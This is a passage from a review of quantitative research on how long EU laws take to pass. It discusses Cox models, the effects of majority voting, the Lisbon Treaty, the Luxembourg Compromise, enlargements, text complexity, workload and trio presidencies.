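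### The Cox model and effects that fade

For his 2007 analysis Golub used a Cox model, named after the statistician David Cox. Each time a proposal passes, the model compares it with all the others that were pending at that moment. The five invented proposals from the introduction to survival analysis show how this works. Let *r* be the unknown hazard ratio between QMV and unanimity:

- **Month 9:** three proposals under QMV and two under unanimity are pending, and one under QMV passes. The probability that it would be this one is *r* / (3*r* + 2).
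- **Month 12:** two proposals are pending under each rule, and one under QMV passes. The probability is *r* / (2*r* + 2).
- **Month 15:** one proposal under QMV and two under unanimity are pending, and one under unanimity passes. The probability is 1 / (*r* + 2).

The estimate is the value of *r* that maximizes the product of the three probabilities, here about 2.3. The calculation uses only the order of the adoptions, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how the chance of adoption rises and falls over time. Golub did have to guess this when he chose the log-logistic curve.

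The basic Cox model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that *r* stays the same from the first month to the last, but for EU laws *r* changes over time. Schulz and König found that proposals under QMV had a much higher chance of adoption than other proposals during the first 300 days, and about the same chance after that. They therefore rejected the Cox model, as Golub had in 1999 based on similar tests.

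In 2007 Golub returned to the model and added a term that lets the effect of qualified majority voting (QMV) change with the logarithm of time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the logarithm of the hazard ratio is 2 − 0.3 × ln(*t*), with *t* in days. The ratio is then 2.7 on day 30 and 1.3 after a year, falls to 1 after about 790 days, and stays below 1 after that. The coefficient of 2 alone describes only the first day. To learn whether QMV helps a proposal that has been pending for a year, one has to combine both coefficients and calculate a margin of error for that day.

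Golub and Steunenberg (2007), in *How Time Affects EU Decision-Making*, did this later the same year and revised several of Golub's results. *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making* (König 2008) quotes them as finding that, for the first eight months of a proposal's life, cooperation slowed decisions more than QMV sped them up. The two effects cancelled out over the next eight months, and after 16 months the effect of QMV was larger. The effects of cooperation and co-decision were indistinguishable at every point, as were those of QMV before and after the Single European Act.

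This is a more plausible account of Parliament's influence than a single figure of 147 percent. A second reading takes months, so hardly any law can pass early under a procedure that includes one. Once a proposal has been pending for over a year, the extra steps matter less, and its progress depends on whether a reluctant government can still block it.

### König's reply

König doubted that the new model had solved the problem. Golub had given neither a theory nor a test to justify using the logarithm of time rather than some other function. More importantly, an effect can appear to fade because the model leaves something out, and König mentioned the policy area and the governments' positions as examples.

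An invented example shows how strong this distortion can be. Half of all proposals are easy and half are hard. Under unanimity, an easy proposal has a 20 percent chance of passing each month and a hard one has a 2 percent chance. QMV permanently doubles these chances to 40 and 4 percent. In the first month, 11 percent of proposals pass under unanimity and 22 percent under QMV, a ratio of 2. After six months, nearly all the easy proposals have passed under QMV, while about a quarter of them remain under unanimity. The average chance that a remaining proposal passes in the next month is now about 6 percent under both rules, a ratio of 1. A researcher who can't tell easy proposals from hard ones would wrongly conclude that QMV no longer speeds up decisions after six months.

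The objection applies to Golub and Steunenberg's results and also to the plots in Schulz and König's own study, where the advantage of QMV disappeared after 300 days. Without a good measure of how contested each proposal is, neither side can tell whether the effect of QMV fades or only appears to fade because the mix of proposals changes.

König also complained that the signs of Golub's coefficients for QMV and Thatcher changed from one article to the next. The QMV sign changed only because the 1999 model describes durations, so a negative sign means faster, while the later models describe the chance of adoption, so a positive sign means faster. QMV sped up laws in all of them. Golub and Steunenberg found that the Thatcher effect itself reversed for later proposals, and explained this by the Fontainebleau summit of June 1984, which settled the budget dispute. According to König's manifesto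 data, Britain's position hardly moved in 1984 and was rarely the most extreme in trade or agriculture. These data don't rule out the Fontainebleau explanation, since a manifesto wouldn't reveal whether a government was holding up unrelated laws to get money back. But the Thatcher variable in the 1999 study covers every proposal from 1979 to 1995, including five years after she left office, so it can't separate her influence from anything else that changed in 1979.

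### Which laws are the contested ones?

Golub defended his focus on directives by arguing that they include the important and controversial laws. König tested this with the Council's agendas. Ministers approve "A-items" as a bundle, usually without debate, because officials have already agreed on them. The ministers themselves discuss the "B-items". Of 8,475 proposals between 1984 and early 2003, 1,266 were B-items.

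König pointed out that regulations supplied far more of these than directives did, for example 362 against 129 between mid-1987 and late 1993. He added that directives weren't consistently more contested even proportionally. In the late 1990s ministers discussed 17 percent of regulations and only 10 percent of directives, but in other periods in his table the share for directives was two to four times as high. Over the whole period, ministers discussed 23 percent of directives, 15 percent of regulations and 10 percent of decisions.

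Both sides therefore have a point. Golub's directives are more contested than the average EU law, but they omit most contested laws, including nearly all of those on farming and fishing. Schulz and König's approach includes them, along with a much larger number of laws that ministers never discussed. Of all the proposals in König's count, 85 percent were A-items. Neither group of researchers ran its model on the B-items alone, which would have come closest to settling the question. (A-items aren't all trivial, since ambassadors sometimes settle a hard dispute before it reaches the ministers.)

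Golub replied to König in the same issue of the journal with *The Study of Decision-Making Speed in the European Union* (2008). Although the exchange was harsh, both sides agreed that QMV sped up lawmaking and that Parliament's involvement slowed it. The sizes of these effects depended heavily on the sample and the period.

### The missing effect after 2004

Later research has challenged even the finding that QMV speeds up decisions. In *Скорость законодательного процесса в Европейском Союзе количественный анализ*, a Russian study of the speed of EU lawmaking, Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022) applied a Cox model to 1,124 directives adopted in 1990–2019. After 2004, the voting rule had no effect on duration, but directives still took longer when Parliament had more say, when they covered new ground and when they were complex. Kaveshnikov and Domanov later specified that the finding on voting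 rules comes from directives under the consultation procedure. QMV clearly sped these up in 1990–94 but made no reliable difference from 1995 on.

Kaveshnikov and Domanov investigated possible reasons in *Влияние отказа от консенсуса на скорость законодательного процесса в Европейском союзе* (2025; roughly, "The effect of abandoning consensus on the speed of the EU's legislative process"), using 2,546 directives and regulations from 1994–2019. Earlier researchers had recorded only whether the treaty allowed a majority vote. Kaveshnikov and Domanov also checked whether ministers had actually adopted the law by consensus or against opposition.

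They first suspected that QMV had lost its effect because ministers seldom use it. Under co-decision, where QMV always applies, about 70 percent of the laws passed by consensus, and the formal rule might not matter if ministers negotiate until everyone agrees. But regulations under the consultation procedure provide evidence against this explanation. Those that ministers could have put to a vote took about the same time whether or not anyone voted against them, while those that legally required unanimity took much longer, as Golub's shadow of the vote predicts.

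Under co-decision, laws that passed by consensus were faster than laws that ministers adopted against opposition. Contested laws are more likely both to take long and to end in a divided vote, so this doesn't mean that voting causes delay.

The authors' second explanation was that Parliament's growing power had cancelled out the benefit of QMV. That may well explain why EU lawmaking as a whole didn't speed up as governments extended QMV. In the 2025 study, giving up consensus in the Council sped laws up, but by less than Parliament's new powers slowed them down. Parliament's growing power can't explain the lack of a QMV effect among consultation directives, though, because Parliament only gives an opinion on these, whatever the voting rule.

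A simpler explanation is that too few cases are left. For 1994–2019 the authors had 226 consultation directives, 126 requiring unanimity and 100 under QMV, and they now consider this group too small to support conclusions. The Lisbon Treaty made the problem worse by moving most laws from consultation to co-decision. Since then, almost every law under QMV has also been a co-decision law, and nearly all the remaining consultation laws require unanimity, so a model can hardly separate the effect of the voting rule from that of Parliament.

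The data also include only laws that passed, as Sloot and Verschuren's did in 1990. This leaves out directives that a single government has blocked for years and makes unanimity look faster than it is.

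## Before-and-after comparisons: treaty reforms, informal agreements and enlargement

Between 2005 and late 2009, laws on farming and fishing took a median of 223 days to get through the Council, while laws on police cooperation and criminal justice took 580. Both went through the consultation procedure, but the farming and fishing laws needed only a qualified majority, while the police and justice laws needed unanimity. A regression that pools all laws will tend to attribute much of the 357-day gap to qualified majority voting (QMV), even if farm laws passed quickly only because farmers have to plan their season. Controlling for policy area helps little when nearly all the laws in a field follow the same rule, because there are hardly any cases that can separate the effect of the field from the effect of the rule.

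Häge, the source of these figures, therefore looked for laws whose subject had stayed the same while the rules for adopting them changed. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 1 December 2009, made such changes.

### The laws that Lisbon changed and the laws it left alone

Häge followed 1,038 legislative proposals from January 2005 to the end of 2011 and matched each old treaty article with its successor. The Lisbon Treaty replaced consultation with co-decision under some articles and left the procedure unchanged under others. If only the proposals under the articles that switched to co-decision slowed down, the new procedure is the likely cause, because a recession or a change of Commission should have slowed the others too.

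Several choices make the two groups easier to compare. The previous change of rules took effect at the start of 2005, so no proposal in the earlier group switched rules halfway. Häge treated proposals still pending on 1 December 2009 as censored on that day. He left out acts that Lisbon classifies as non-legislative, because most of these had passed under consultation and hardly any under co-decision. He also measured durations only up to the Council's first decision, so a second or third reading can't lengthen them. That decision could be an informal "general approach", in which ministers settle their position before the formal vote.

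| Laws under articles that | Proposals before / after Lisbon | Median days before | Median days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| moved from consultation to co-decision | 200 / 75 | 251 | 581 |
| stayed under consultation | 85 / 17 | 389 | 370 |
| stayed under co-decision | 460 / 201 | 439 | 444 |
| **Agriculture and fisheries:** moved to co-decision | 127 / 43 | 223 | over 544 |
| stayed under co-decision | 28 / 6 | – | – |
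| **Justice and home affairs:** moved to co-decision | 59 / 22 | 580 | 581 |
| stayed under co-decision | 37 / 11 | 589 | 365 |

The median decision time more than doubled where co-decision replaced consultation. In the two groups without a change of procedure, it moved by 19 days and 5 days, which could easily be chance. Agriculture accounts for most of the slowdown. After Lisbon, 54 percent of the farm and fisheries proposals were still pending after 544 days, so their true median must be longer than 544 days. The Council decided these matters by QMV both before and after Lisbon, so the voting rule can't explain the change. According to Häge, this was the first time anyone could separate the effects of co-decision and the voting rule on a large scale.

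The agricultural result has two weaknesses. Only one of the six farm proposals in the comparison group had passed by the end of the study, so the comparison can't show whether farm laws in general were taking longer to pass. The data also cover only the first two years of co-decision in agriculture, when farm ministers and Parliament had little practice in negotiating with each other. Golub's early estimate for co-decision shares this second problem. Still, inexperience seems unlikely to explain all of an increase of more than 320 days.

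Part of the extra time probably went into talks with Parliament. When the two institutions aim to agree at first reading, the Council often records its first decision only after the trilogues have produced a deal. Häge suspects that ministers also bargain harder among themselves, because each wants the Council's opening position to be as close as possible to their own.

### Why the effect of majority voting can't be isolated

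In justice and home affairs, the median duration barely changed. Most of these laws had moved from unanimity to QMV and to co-decision on the same day. Co-decision may have slowed them down about as much as QMV sped them up, or neither rule may have mattered.

Sorting all the laws by voting rule largely repeats the comparison for justice and home affairs, which accounts for 71 of the 90 proposals under articles that moved from unanimity to QMV. The median time for that group rose from 580 days to 596. It fell from 362 to 330 where unanimity stayed and rose from 433 to 449 where QMV had applied all along.

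The figures don't establish how much time QMV saved in justice and home affairs. In agriculture, co-decision multiplied the median by at least 2.4. If it did the same in justice and home affairs, then by a rough calculation QMV must have cut the time by about 59 percent to leave the median at 581 days. However, laws in this field that had been under co-decision all along got faster, from 589 days to 365. If that reflects a general speed-up in the field, QMV need only have cut the time by 34 percent. The 365-day figure is based on only four laws that passed, so the speed-up may not be real. And if co-decision had no effect in this field, QMV may have had none.

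Telling these possibilities apart requires laws for which only one of the two rules changed. Häge found ten proposals, four from before Lisbon and six from after it, in areas that moved to QMV while co-decision applied throughout. Another ten, in justice and home affairs, were in areas that moved to co-decision while QMV applied throughout. Laws passed faster after the move to QMV and slightly slower after the move to co-decision, as most theories predict, but twenty proposals are too few to support a conclusion.

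This gap in the evidence doesn't show up in an ordinary regression. Häge ran a Cox model on the same 1,038 proposals and found that QMV sped up decisions by a large and statistically significant amount. Such a model assumes that each rule has a separate effect, and it relies on that assumption to estimate results for combinations of rules that hardly occur. It also compares farm laws with police laws, which the before-and-after design avoids. The earlier studies may still be right about QMV, but their estimates depend on assumptions as well as data, and Häge prefers to reserve judgment.

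His objection is weaker for the early decades. Co-decision didn't exist before 1993, so it can't explain any effect on decision times that studies of the 1970s attribute to QMV, though the subject of the proposals still could.

### The total effect of a treaty

A treaty changes many rules at once, and a government deciding whether to sign one may care more about the combined effect than about each part. Bølstad and Cross (2016), in *Not all Treaties are Created Equal*, estimated this combined effect for the Amsterdam, Nice and Lisbon treaties with an interrupted time series. In its simplest form, the method fits the equation

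duration = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *E* + *d* × (*E* × *t*),

where *t* is the time since the treaty took effect (negative for earlier dates) and *E* is 0 before the treaty and 1 after it. The coefficient *b* is the trend before the treaty, *c* is the jump when it took effect, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards.

Suppose that laws take 600 days when a treaty takes effect, and that this time has been rising by two days a month. It then drops to 540 days and rises by one day a month, so *c* is −60 and *d* is −1. After two years laws take 564 days, while the old trend would have led to 648, so the estimated gain is 84 days. Comparing the averages before and after the treaty would understate this gain, because laws were already slowing down.

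Bølstad and Cross chose this design because governments decide which subjects move to QMV. Governments may give up their vetoes mainly on subjects where they already agree, so laws on those subjects would have passed quickly under any rule. A time series of all laws avoids this problem because it doesn't compare laws under different rules.

They found that the Amsterdam treaty had been very successful in speeding up lawmaking, while neither Nice nor Lisbon had made a notable difference. The Amsterdam result fits the fact that the treaty introduced first-reading deals. The treaty also extended co-decision, which by itself should have slowed lawmaking, so first-reading deals may have saved even more time than the overall speed-up suggests. But the method can't separate a treaty's effect from the effects of other events around the same date. Amsterdam took effect on 1 May 1999, a few weeks after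 the entire Commission had resigned and a few weeks before a European election.

Their result for Lisbon is harder to reconcile with Häge's. About a quarter of the proposals he studied fell under articles that moved to co-decision, and the median duration for these rose by 330 days. That should have raised the average for all laws by 80 or 90 days. A change of this size may be hard to detect because durations in the EU vary so much.

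### The Luxembourg Compromise and the Paris summit

Governments can also agree to change how they decide without amending a treaty. Under the Treaty of Rome (1957), QMV was to replace unanimity on many subjects on 1 January 1966. In June 1965 Charles de Gaulle ordered French officials to stay away from the Council. This "empty chair" crisis ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise. When a majority decision touched a country's "very important interests", the compromise committed ministers to seek a solution acceptable to all within a reasonable time. France added that in such cases the talks must continue until everyone agreed. The other five governments didn't accept this, and the text records the disagreement without resolving it.

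At a summit in Paris in December 1974, the leaders of the nine member states declared it necessary to "renounce the practice" of making every decision depend on unanimous consent. They declared this "whatever their respective positions" on the Luxembourg Compromise, so the original dispute was again left open. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons a few days later that nothing had changed.

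Most scholars have agreed with Wilson. They hold that the Paris declaration had no effect and that the veto the compromise had given every government survived into the 1980s. Anthony Teasdale wrote in 1993 that hundreds of proposals had died in the Council without anyone formally invoking the compromise. Andrew Moravcsik added in 1998 that Britain had opposed a general return to voting and the treaty required unanimity for nearly all decisions anyway.

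Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, point out that this account rests on little evidence. Much of it consists of officials' conflicting memories of how often ministers voted. A senior Council lawyer recalled a few isolated votes a year, rising to about ten in 1980. A Belgian diplomat put the total for 1974–79 at around 35, although he joined the ambassadors' committee only in 1982. The Commission described majority voting as standard practice by 1977. A count of votes would also understate the effect of majority voting if, as in Golub's "shadow of the vote", the threat of a vote is enough to make a reluctant government settle.

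The Paris declaration should have been an easy case for a theory of informal change. It aimed to speed up decisions, the governments broadly agreed that some of them were abusing the veto, and the Commission supported it. Golub and Ovádek expected the Commission to respond by proposing more laws under treaty articles that allow QMV. They expected the Council to switch fewer of these proposals to articles requiring unanimity, and to adopt proposals under QMV faster than before.

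In the first case, the Commission explicitly relied on the declaration. In April 1975 it proposed temporarily suspending customs duties on various farm and fish products under Article 43, which allowed qualified majority voting. The Council had always insisted on Article 28, which nearly always required unanimity. A Commission official reported in May that the prospect of a vote had isolated Ireland and was speeding up the talks. In June, however, the Council adopted the law under Article 28. Ireland got higher duties on mackerel and herring than the Commission had proposed, and the Council removed canned salmon from the list. It also removed bitter oranges as a concession to Italy.

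The other tariff cases from 1973–76 followed the same pattern. The Commission based 11 of 13 such proposals on Article 43 before the summit and 10 of 15 after it. In each period, the Council switched all but one of these Article 43 proposals to unanimity. The Article 43 proposals took 93 days on average before the summit and 100 after it.

For the larger test, Golub and Ovádek collected 1,616 proposals from 1973 to 1976 and followed them until the end of 1980. They kept only proposals based directly on a treaty article, to exclude routine business. No enlargement or major treaty change fell within this period, so the summit is the only big institutional event in the middle of it. Contrary to Moravcsik's claim, about 70 percent of the proposals were formally under QMV, including about a fifth of the directives. Both the number and share of proposals under QMV fell after the summit.

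In their Cox model for all three types of law, QMV raised a pending proposal's chance of adoption by nearly 30 percent after three weeks, 70 percent after three months and 125 percent after a year. The summit didn't detectably change this advantage. Based on the published standard error, the hazard ratio between QMV and unanimity was between 36 percent lower and 14 percent higher after the summit than before, so a large boost from the declaration is very unlikely.

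The estimates for directives are less stable. Before the summit, a directive under QMV was about five times as likely to pass at any given moment as one under unanimity. Golub and Ovádek report a factor of about 3.3 for the later period, but their coefficients show that this compares QMV after the summit with unanimity before it. The factor within the later period is about 2.2. The fall from 5 to 2.2 is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, and it could be due to chance, since the data include only about 40 directives under QMV.

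Golub and Ovádek agree with the conventional account that the Paris summit changed nothing, but for the opposite reason. In their view, QMV had worked all along, so the leaders had nothing to restore. They note that the Commission, while preparing for the summit, counted only five QMV proposals that governments were improperly blocking.

Their evidence that nothing changed in 1974 is stronger than their evidence that QMV had always worked. The before-and-after comparison holds most other things constant. The claim about QMV comes from comparing proposals under different voting rules in the same years, which is the comparison Häge warns about. The model separates directives, regulations and decisions, and the results hold up when it includes governments' ideological differences. But if farm and customs laws had to pass quickly for practical reasons, they would make QMV look faster even if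 no minister expected a vote.

The tariff cases are weak evidence for Golub and Ovádek's view. If every government had a veto regardless of the treaty, the Council had little reason to keep changing the legal basis from Article 43 to Article 28, except perhaps to avoid a precedent. But in 1974 the governments and the Commission all believed that vetoes were holding up decisions, and Golub and Ovádek don't explain why they would have been so wrong about their own meetings.

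### Consensus where a vote is possible

In their study of giving up consensus in the Council (2025), Kaveshnikov and Domanov found that more recent consultation laws also passed faster where ministers could vote, whether or not anyone voted against them. Golub and Ovádek's account of the 1970s would predict this pattern.

Kaveshnikov and Domanov conclude that the EU can save little more time by giving up consensus. This is plausible for subjects already under QMV, because recorded votes are not visibly faster than voluntary consensus. It's less convincing for taxation or family law, where every government still has a legal veto. QMV could save time there, although such laws are only a small part of what the EU adopts.

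### Enlargement without a comparison group

The Lisbon Treaty changed the procedure for only some laws, so researchers can compare those laws with the ones it didn't affect. An enlargement changes the membership for every law on the same day, so researchers can only compare the periods before and after it, and their results conflict.

Golub (1999) found that enlargement had no clear effect on how long directives took. His 2007 study and the one by Hertz and Leuffen then reached opposite results. Two later studies focus on particular enlargements. *The Impact of the Eastern Enlargement on the Decision-Making Capacity* (Toshkov 2017) covers the accession of ten mostly Central and Eastern European countries in May 2004. *The impact of the EU enlargement on the speed of decision-making* (Kaveshnikov and Domanov 2023) covers that enlargement and the one of 1995, when Austria, Finland and Sweden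 joined.

| Study | Laws | Periods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golub (2007) | directives, 1968–98 | each larger membership with the six members of 1968–72 | faster |
| Hertz and Leuffen | directives, regulations and decisions, 1976–2006 | pairs of memberships from ten states upward | slower |
| Toshkov | co-decision laws, 1994–2012 | before and after May 2004 | no change overall, directives faster |
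| Kaveshnikov and Domanov | directives and regulations | two years before and after each enlargement | unclear for 1995, faster in 2004 |

Part of the conflict could come from the baseline. Golub measured every larger membership against 1968–72, and Kaveshnikov and Domanov suspect that de Gaulle's policies had made those years unusually slow. This can't be the whole explanation, because de Gaulle resigned in April 1969. Hertz and Leuffen's data start in 1976, when the community already had nine members, so those early years can't influence their result. They also included all three types of law. If directives got faster while routine decisions got slower, a study of directives and a study of everything could reach opposite results without either being wrong. (Even the reading of Golub's result varies, since Toshkov cites it as showing no effect.)

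Kaveshnikov and Domanov also question Hertz and Leuffen's comparisons. Neither the step from 10 to 12 members nor the step from 12 to 15 had a significant effect, but the difference between 10 and 15 was significant. Similarly, lawmaking with 25 members was significantly slower than with 12 or 10, but not than with 15. Kaveshnikov and Domanov find this paradoxical, but two slowdowns can each be too small to detect and still add up to one that is detectable. Periods further apart also differ more in other ways, such as the powers of Parliament, so anything that slowed lawmaking gradually would produce the same pattern as a growing membership.

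A much simpler estimate, Ovádek's regression on 16,289 proposals from the whole history of the EU, has the same problem. In it, each additional member state is associated with four to five more days per law. At that rate, the ten countries that joined in 2004 would have added about a month and a half. But the number of members rose almost without interruption until Britain left in 2020, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of new members from other changes over time.

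Toshkov compared the share of co-decision proposals still pending after a given number of days. The curves for proposals made before and after the enlargement of 1 May 2004 are almost the same. Among directives, however, more than 60 percent of the later proposals passed within two years, compared with just under half of the earlier ones. The comparison doesn't control for other variables, and Toshkov suspects that part of the gain came from the growing use of first-reading deals. He considers it extremely hard to separate the effect of enlargement from everything else that changed.

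Enlargement could also block laws without affecting measured durations, because the Commission may not propose a law that it expects a larger Council to reject. Toshkov therefore also counted the laws adopted by the Council, alone or with Parliament. Between the five years before mid-2004 and the five years after, directives fell from 276 to 220, but regulations rose slightly and decisions rose from 1,131 to 1,340. These totals show no sign of paralysis, although they can't show whether the EU needed more laws than it adopted.

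One possible reason the feared gridlock didn't occur is that, on most issues, the new members' positions lay within the range of the old members' positions. In a spatial model, adding members within that range leaves the set of possible deals largely unchanged. Toshkov found that East and West opposed each other as blocs in only a few areas, such as asylum and climate change.

Kaveshnikov and Domanov's estimates for the 2004 enlargement look larger. In their Cox model, a pending law was 23 percent more likely to pass at any moment after the enlargement. Their interrupted time series analysis implies that laws adopted just after the enlargement took 57 percent less time than expected from the earlier trend. For the 1995 enlargement, the two methods show opposite effects, and Kaveshnikov and Domanov consider those estimates unreliable.

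The 57 percent drop probably exaggerates any real acceleration. Kaveshnikov and Domanov sorted laws by date of adoption, so their figures are backward lags. If the Council adopted long-pending proposals before the new members joined, the laws adopted just before May 2004 would have been unusually old and those adopted just afterwards unusually young. Their model's other results fit this explanation, since durations rose again after the enlargement, fast enough to cancel the gain within about 15 months (assuming that the model measures time in days, as its very small coefficients suggest). An average directive took about two years, so the 15 old members had also largely negotiated among themselves many of the laws adopted in the two years after the enlargement.

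Kaveshnikov and Domanov attribute the remaining acceleration to the Council's preparations. Before the new members joined, the Council adopted new rules of procedure to make its meetings more efficient. In *How the Enlargement Affects European Union Legislative Process* (2024), Kaveshnikov and Domanov repeated the analysis with improved models, again found a significant acceleration in 2004, and named better working methods as the most likely cause. Nugent (2015), in *Enlargements and Their Impact on EU Governance and Decision-Making*, argues more broadly that every enlargement except the first prompted treaty changes or other reforms that made decisions more efficient.

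If that is right, the conflicting studies partly answer different questions. Hertz and Leuffen studied what happens when more governments have to agree and everything else stays the same. A comparison of the years before and after 2004 measures the combined effect of the new members and the reforms that the EU made to accommodate them. Both results could be correct if a larger Council is slower by itself but the reforms made up for it. In that case, the smooth enlargement of 2004 is a poor guide to an enlargement without comparable reforms.

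## Studies of individual proposals: workload, complexity, presidencies and negotiators

Treaties and enlargements change the rules for hundreds of proposals at once, so they can't explain why one law takes three months and another takes three years when the same governments negotiate both in the same year under the same procedure. Several researchers have therefore studied the proposals themselves and the people who handle them. Their main difficulty is telling whether the features they measure cause delay, because none of those features arises by chance. A dispute that slows a law down can also make its text longer, attract more lobbyists and push governments into a package deal.

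### Long texts and difficult texts

Earlier studies mostly ignored a proposal's content or, as Hobmaier (2023) points out in *Legislative Duration in the European Union*, counted its recitals, the numbered reasons that come before the articles of an EU law. In *Policy complexity and legislative duration in the European Union*, Hurka and Haag (2020) measured three kinds of complexity in 889 co-decision proposals from 2009 to 2018. Structural complexity is the size of the text, measured by counting recitals, paragraphs, subparagraphs, points and indents. Relational complexity comes from links between parts of the proposal and links to existing EU law. Linguistic complexity is the text's word entropy, a measure of how varied its vocabulary is.

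The entropy of a text is the sum of −*p* × log₂(*p*) over all its different words, where *p* is the share of the text that each word makes up. A text that uses five words equally often has an entropy of 2.3 bits. If one of the five makes up half the text and the others an eighth each, the entropy drops to 2 bits, so a more repetitive text counts as simpler.

In *How policy complexity affects the duration of legislative negotiations in the EU* (2019), Hurka and Haag compare very simple proposals (at the 5th percentile) with very complex ones (at the 95th). They measure duration up to the law's publication in the EU's Official Journal, a slightly later end point than most other researchers use. Size had by far the clearest effect. Large proposals took longer than small ones, and the gap was widest after about two years and then narrowed. Links to other law had a much smaller effect, which appeared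 late in the process.

The gap can narrow after two years even if size matters as much as before. Suppose that each month 8 percent of the small proposals still pending pass, and 4 percent of the large ones, a constant hazard ratio of about 2. After six months, 61 percent of the small proposals and 78 percent of the large ones are still pending. The gap grows to 26 points after 18 months, then shrinks to 12 after four years because by then few proposals of either size remain.

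The result for language is different because the two curves crossed, which a constant hazard ratio can't produce. Proposals in varied language were slower at first, but after about two years the linguistically simple ones were harder to finish. Hurka and Haag traced this to proposals that repeatedly empower the Commission to adopt detailed rules later. The repeated wording makes the text look simple, but the transfer of power gives Parliament, Council and Commission something to dispute. Word entropy, or how varied the wording is, is therefore a doubtful measure of how hard a law is to understand.

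Hurka and Haag measured the Commission's original proposals, so slow negotiations can't have lengthened the texts. Ambitious laws may be both long and contested, which is harder to rule out. If so, cutting the text without cutting the ambition would save little time. The Commission might also write in more detail when it expects trouble. Hobmaier tested whether the complexity of proposals depended on the circumstances in which the Commission wrote them, and rejected the idea. But general circumstances, such as the ideological distance between governments, don't show whether a particular law is likely to cause a dispute.

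Hobmaier's own analysis, a master's thesis supervised by Hurka, suggests that politics can matter more than a proposal's length. Complexity delayed adoption, though less so as time went on. Yet highly complex proposals negotiated by governments close together on the left–right scale were more likely to have passed after a given time than simple proposals negotiated by governments far apart. Disagreement about European integration, however, was associated with faster decisions, which is hard to explain and suggests that this measure reflects something else.

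### Consultation and conflict among stakeholders

Before proposing a law, the Commission usually consults companies, unions, charities and other interest groups. Rasmussen and Toshkov found in 2013 that laws took longer if interest groups had been involved at this stage, according to Lei (2023), in *Political factors affecting European Union legislative decision-making speed*. The extra time doesn't include the consultation itself, because the time is measured from the proposal onwards. The consultation might have alerted governments to objections they would otherwise have missed. Or the Commission may consult most widely on laws that would be difficult anyway, in which case skipping the consultation would save no time after the proposal.

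Lei's results favor the second explanation, because they concern what the groups said and not just whether they took part. Laws took longer when stakeholders disagreed more sharply in public consultations. Negative opinions from stakeholders were also associated with longer negotiations when the member states were divided. Toshkov and other colleagues, also in 2013, had found that activity by interest groups neither delayed laws nor sped them up, which would make sense if the amount of lobbying matters less than how much the lobbyists disagree.

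Lei also reconstructed negotiations step by step to check that the disagreements had caused the delay. This helps, but it's difficult to separate the effect of stakeholders from that of governments. If a law threatens an industry concentrated in one country, both the companies and their government will object, and the government might have objected without hearing from the companies.

### Does a longer queue slow a proposal down?

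Golub's 1999 study of directives supports the idea that a backlog puts pressure on the Council. For each proposal, he added the number of new proposals made that year to the number left over from earlier years. Each additional proposal in this total shortened the expected time to a decision by 0.7 percent. These reductions compound, so 100 more proposals would halve the expected time, though his standard errors imply a range of about 10 to 70 percent for that reduction. The true uncertainty is larger, because all proposals from the same year share the same total and the 1,141 proposals come from only 22 years. Anything else that changed from year to year could also affect the result.

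Sloot and Verschuren had reported a similar pattern in 1990, but it could have arisen because they left out pending proposals. Proposals from the last years of their study period appear in their data only if they were adopted quickly. If the backlog was larger in those years, large backlogs would coincide with short durations even if backlog had no effect on speed. Golub's survival model avoids this mistake.

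Accounts of Golub's later findings differ. In König's comparison of the published models, a larger backlog raised the chance of adoption in Golub's 2007 study, as it had in 1999 and 2002. *Time is of the essence* (Kirpsza 2022) cites the 2007 study as evidence that a heavier workload lengthens decision-making. Unlike in the earlier studies, the backlog's effect in 2007 weakened as a proposal got older. Such an effect can eventually reverse and cause delay, which may explain Kirpsza's reading. Golub and Steunenberg then concluded that a large backlog makes the Council deal with new proposals faster but doesn't help the most controversial ones.

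That is what one would expect if ministers respond to pressure by clearing the easy proposals first. Their output rises and the typical new proposal moves quickly, while difficult proposals remain stuck. A short average decision time can therefore hide a growing number of deadlocked proposals.

Other studies also disagree about workload. Kirpsza reports that Klüver and Sagarzazu (2013), in *Ideological congruency and decision-making speed*, found that it lengthened decision-making, and that Hurka and Haag found that it shortened decision-making in the years after the Lisbon Treaty. Hurka and Haag's model accounts for the complexity of each text, so easy proposals in busy years are less likely to explain their result than Golub's.

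The estimated effect of workload depends on how it is measured. The clearest example is van Gruisen (2019), *The Trio Presidency and the Efficiency of Council Decision-Making*, which includes workload only as a control variable. Using the same database, it finds that workload slows decisions in one model and speeds them up in another. In a model of monthly averages, each additional proposal that the Commission made in the same month lengthened the time to a first agreement in the Council by about 1 percent, although the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. In a model of individual proposals, each additional proposal in the same year raised a proposal's chance of adoption by about 1 percent, which implies faster decisions.

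Both results could be true. The Commission may present major reforms together, so that the proposals in a busy month are unusually demanding. A busy year might instead reflect a period in which governments broadly agree. Neither explanation would mean that the number of pending proposals itself affected how long decisions took.

Slow decisions can also cause a backlog. If governments disagree for several years, proposals pile up and new ones move slowly, so a heavy workload will appear to delay decisions even if nobody is short of time. An EU-wide total is also a crude measure of workload, since a transport law doesn't wait for the farm ministers to finish their agenda. A better test would compare similar proposals pending at the same time before ministers and committees with different workloads. For now, the evidence that a backlog speeds up new proposals is somewhat better than the evidence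 that it delays them, but neither effect is established well enough to support a forecast.

### The presidency and its 18-month agenda

According to Häge's review *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, research clearly shows that the country chairing the Council (the presidency) can influence both the schedule and the content of proposals, at least under certain conditions. It is still an open question how large these effects are in general.

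Such influence can also cause delay. The average co-decision law takes about 20 months and a presidency lasts six, so at least four presidencies handle each such law. One may be close to a compromise when its term ends, and the next may have different priorities. To reduce this problem, since January 2007 groups of three successive presidencies have had to agree on a joint 18-month agenda. These groups, known as trios, combine countries that differ in size, location and length of membership.

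Van Gruisen studied whether the trios made the Council faster by measuring the time until its first agreement on 1,927 proposals from 2000 to 2012. The reform is unusually easy to study separately from the rest of the Lisbon package because Germany started it in January 2007, almost three years before the treaty took effect. The only other institutional change that month was the accession of Bulgaria and Romania, which van Gruisen expected to slow decisions if anything.

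An interrupted time series analysis covering 30 months on each side of that date gives a coefficient of −0.18, meaning that decisions took about 16 percent less time. A proposal that would otherwise have taken 15 months would be decided about 75 days sooner. But the standard error is 0.10, so the data are compatible with anything from a 31 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase. Van Gruisen ran an ordinary regression as a check, and the effect was similar in size but not statistically significant.

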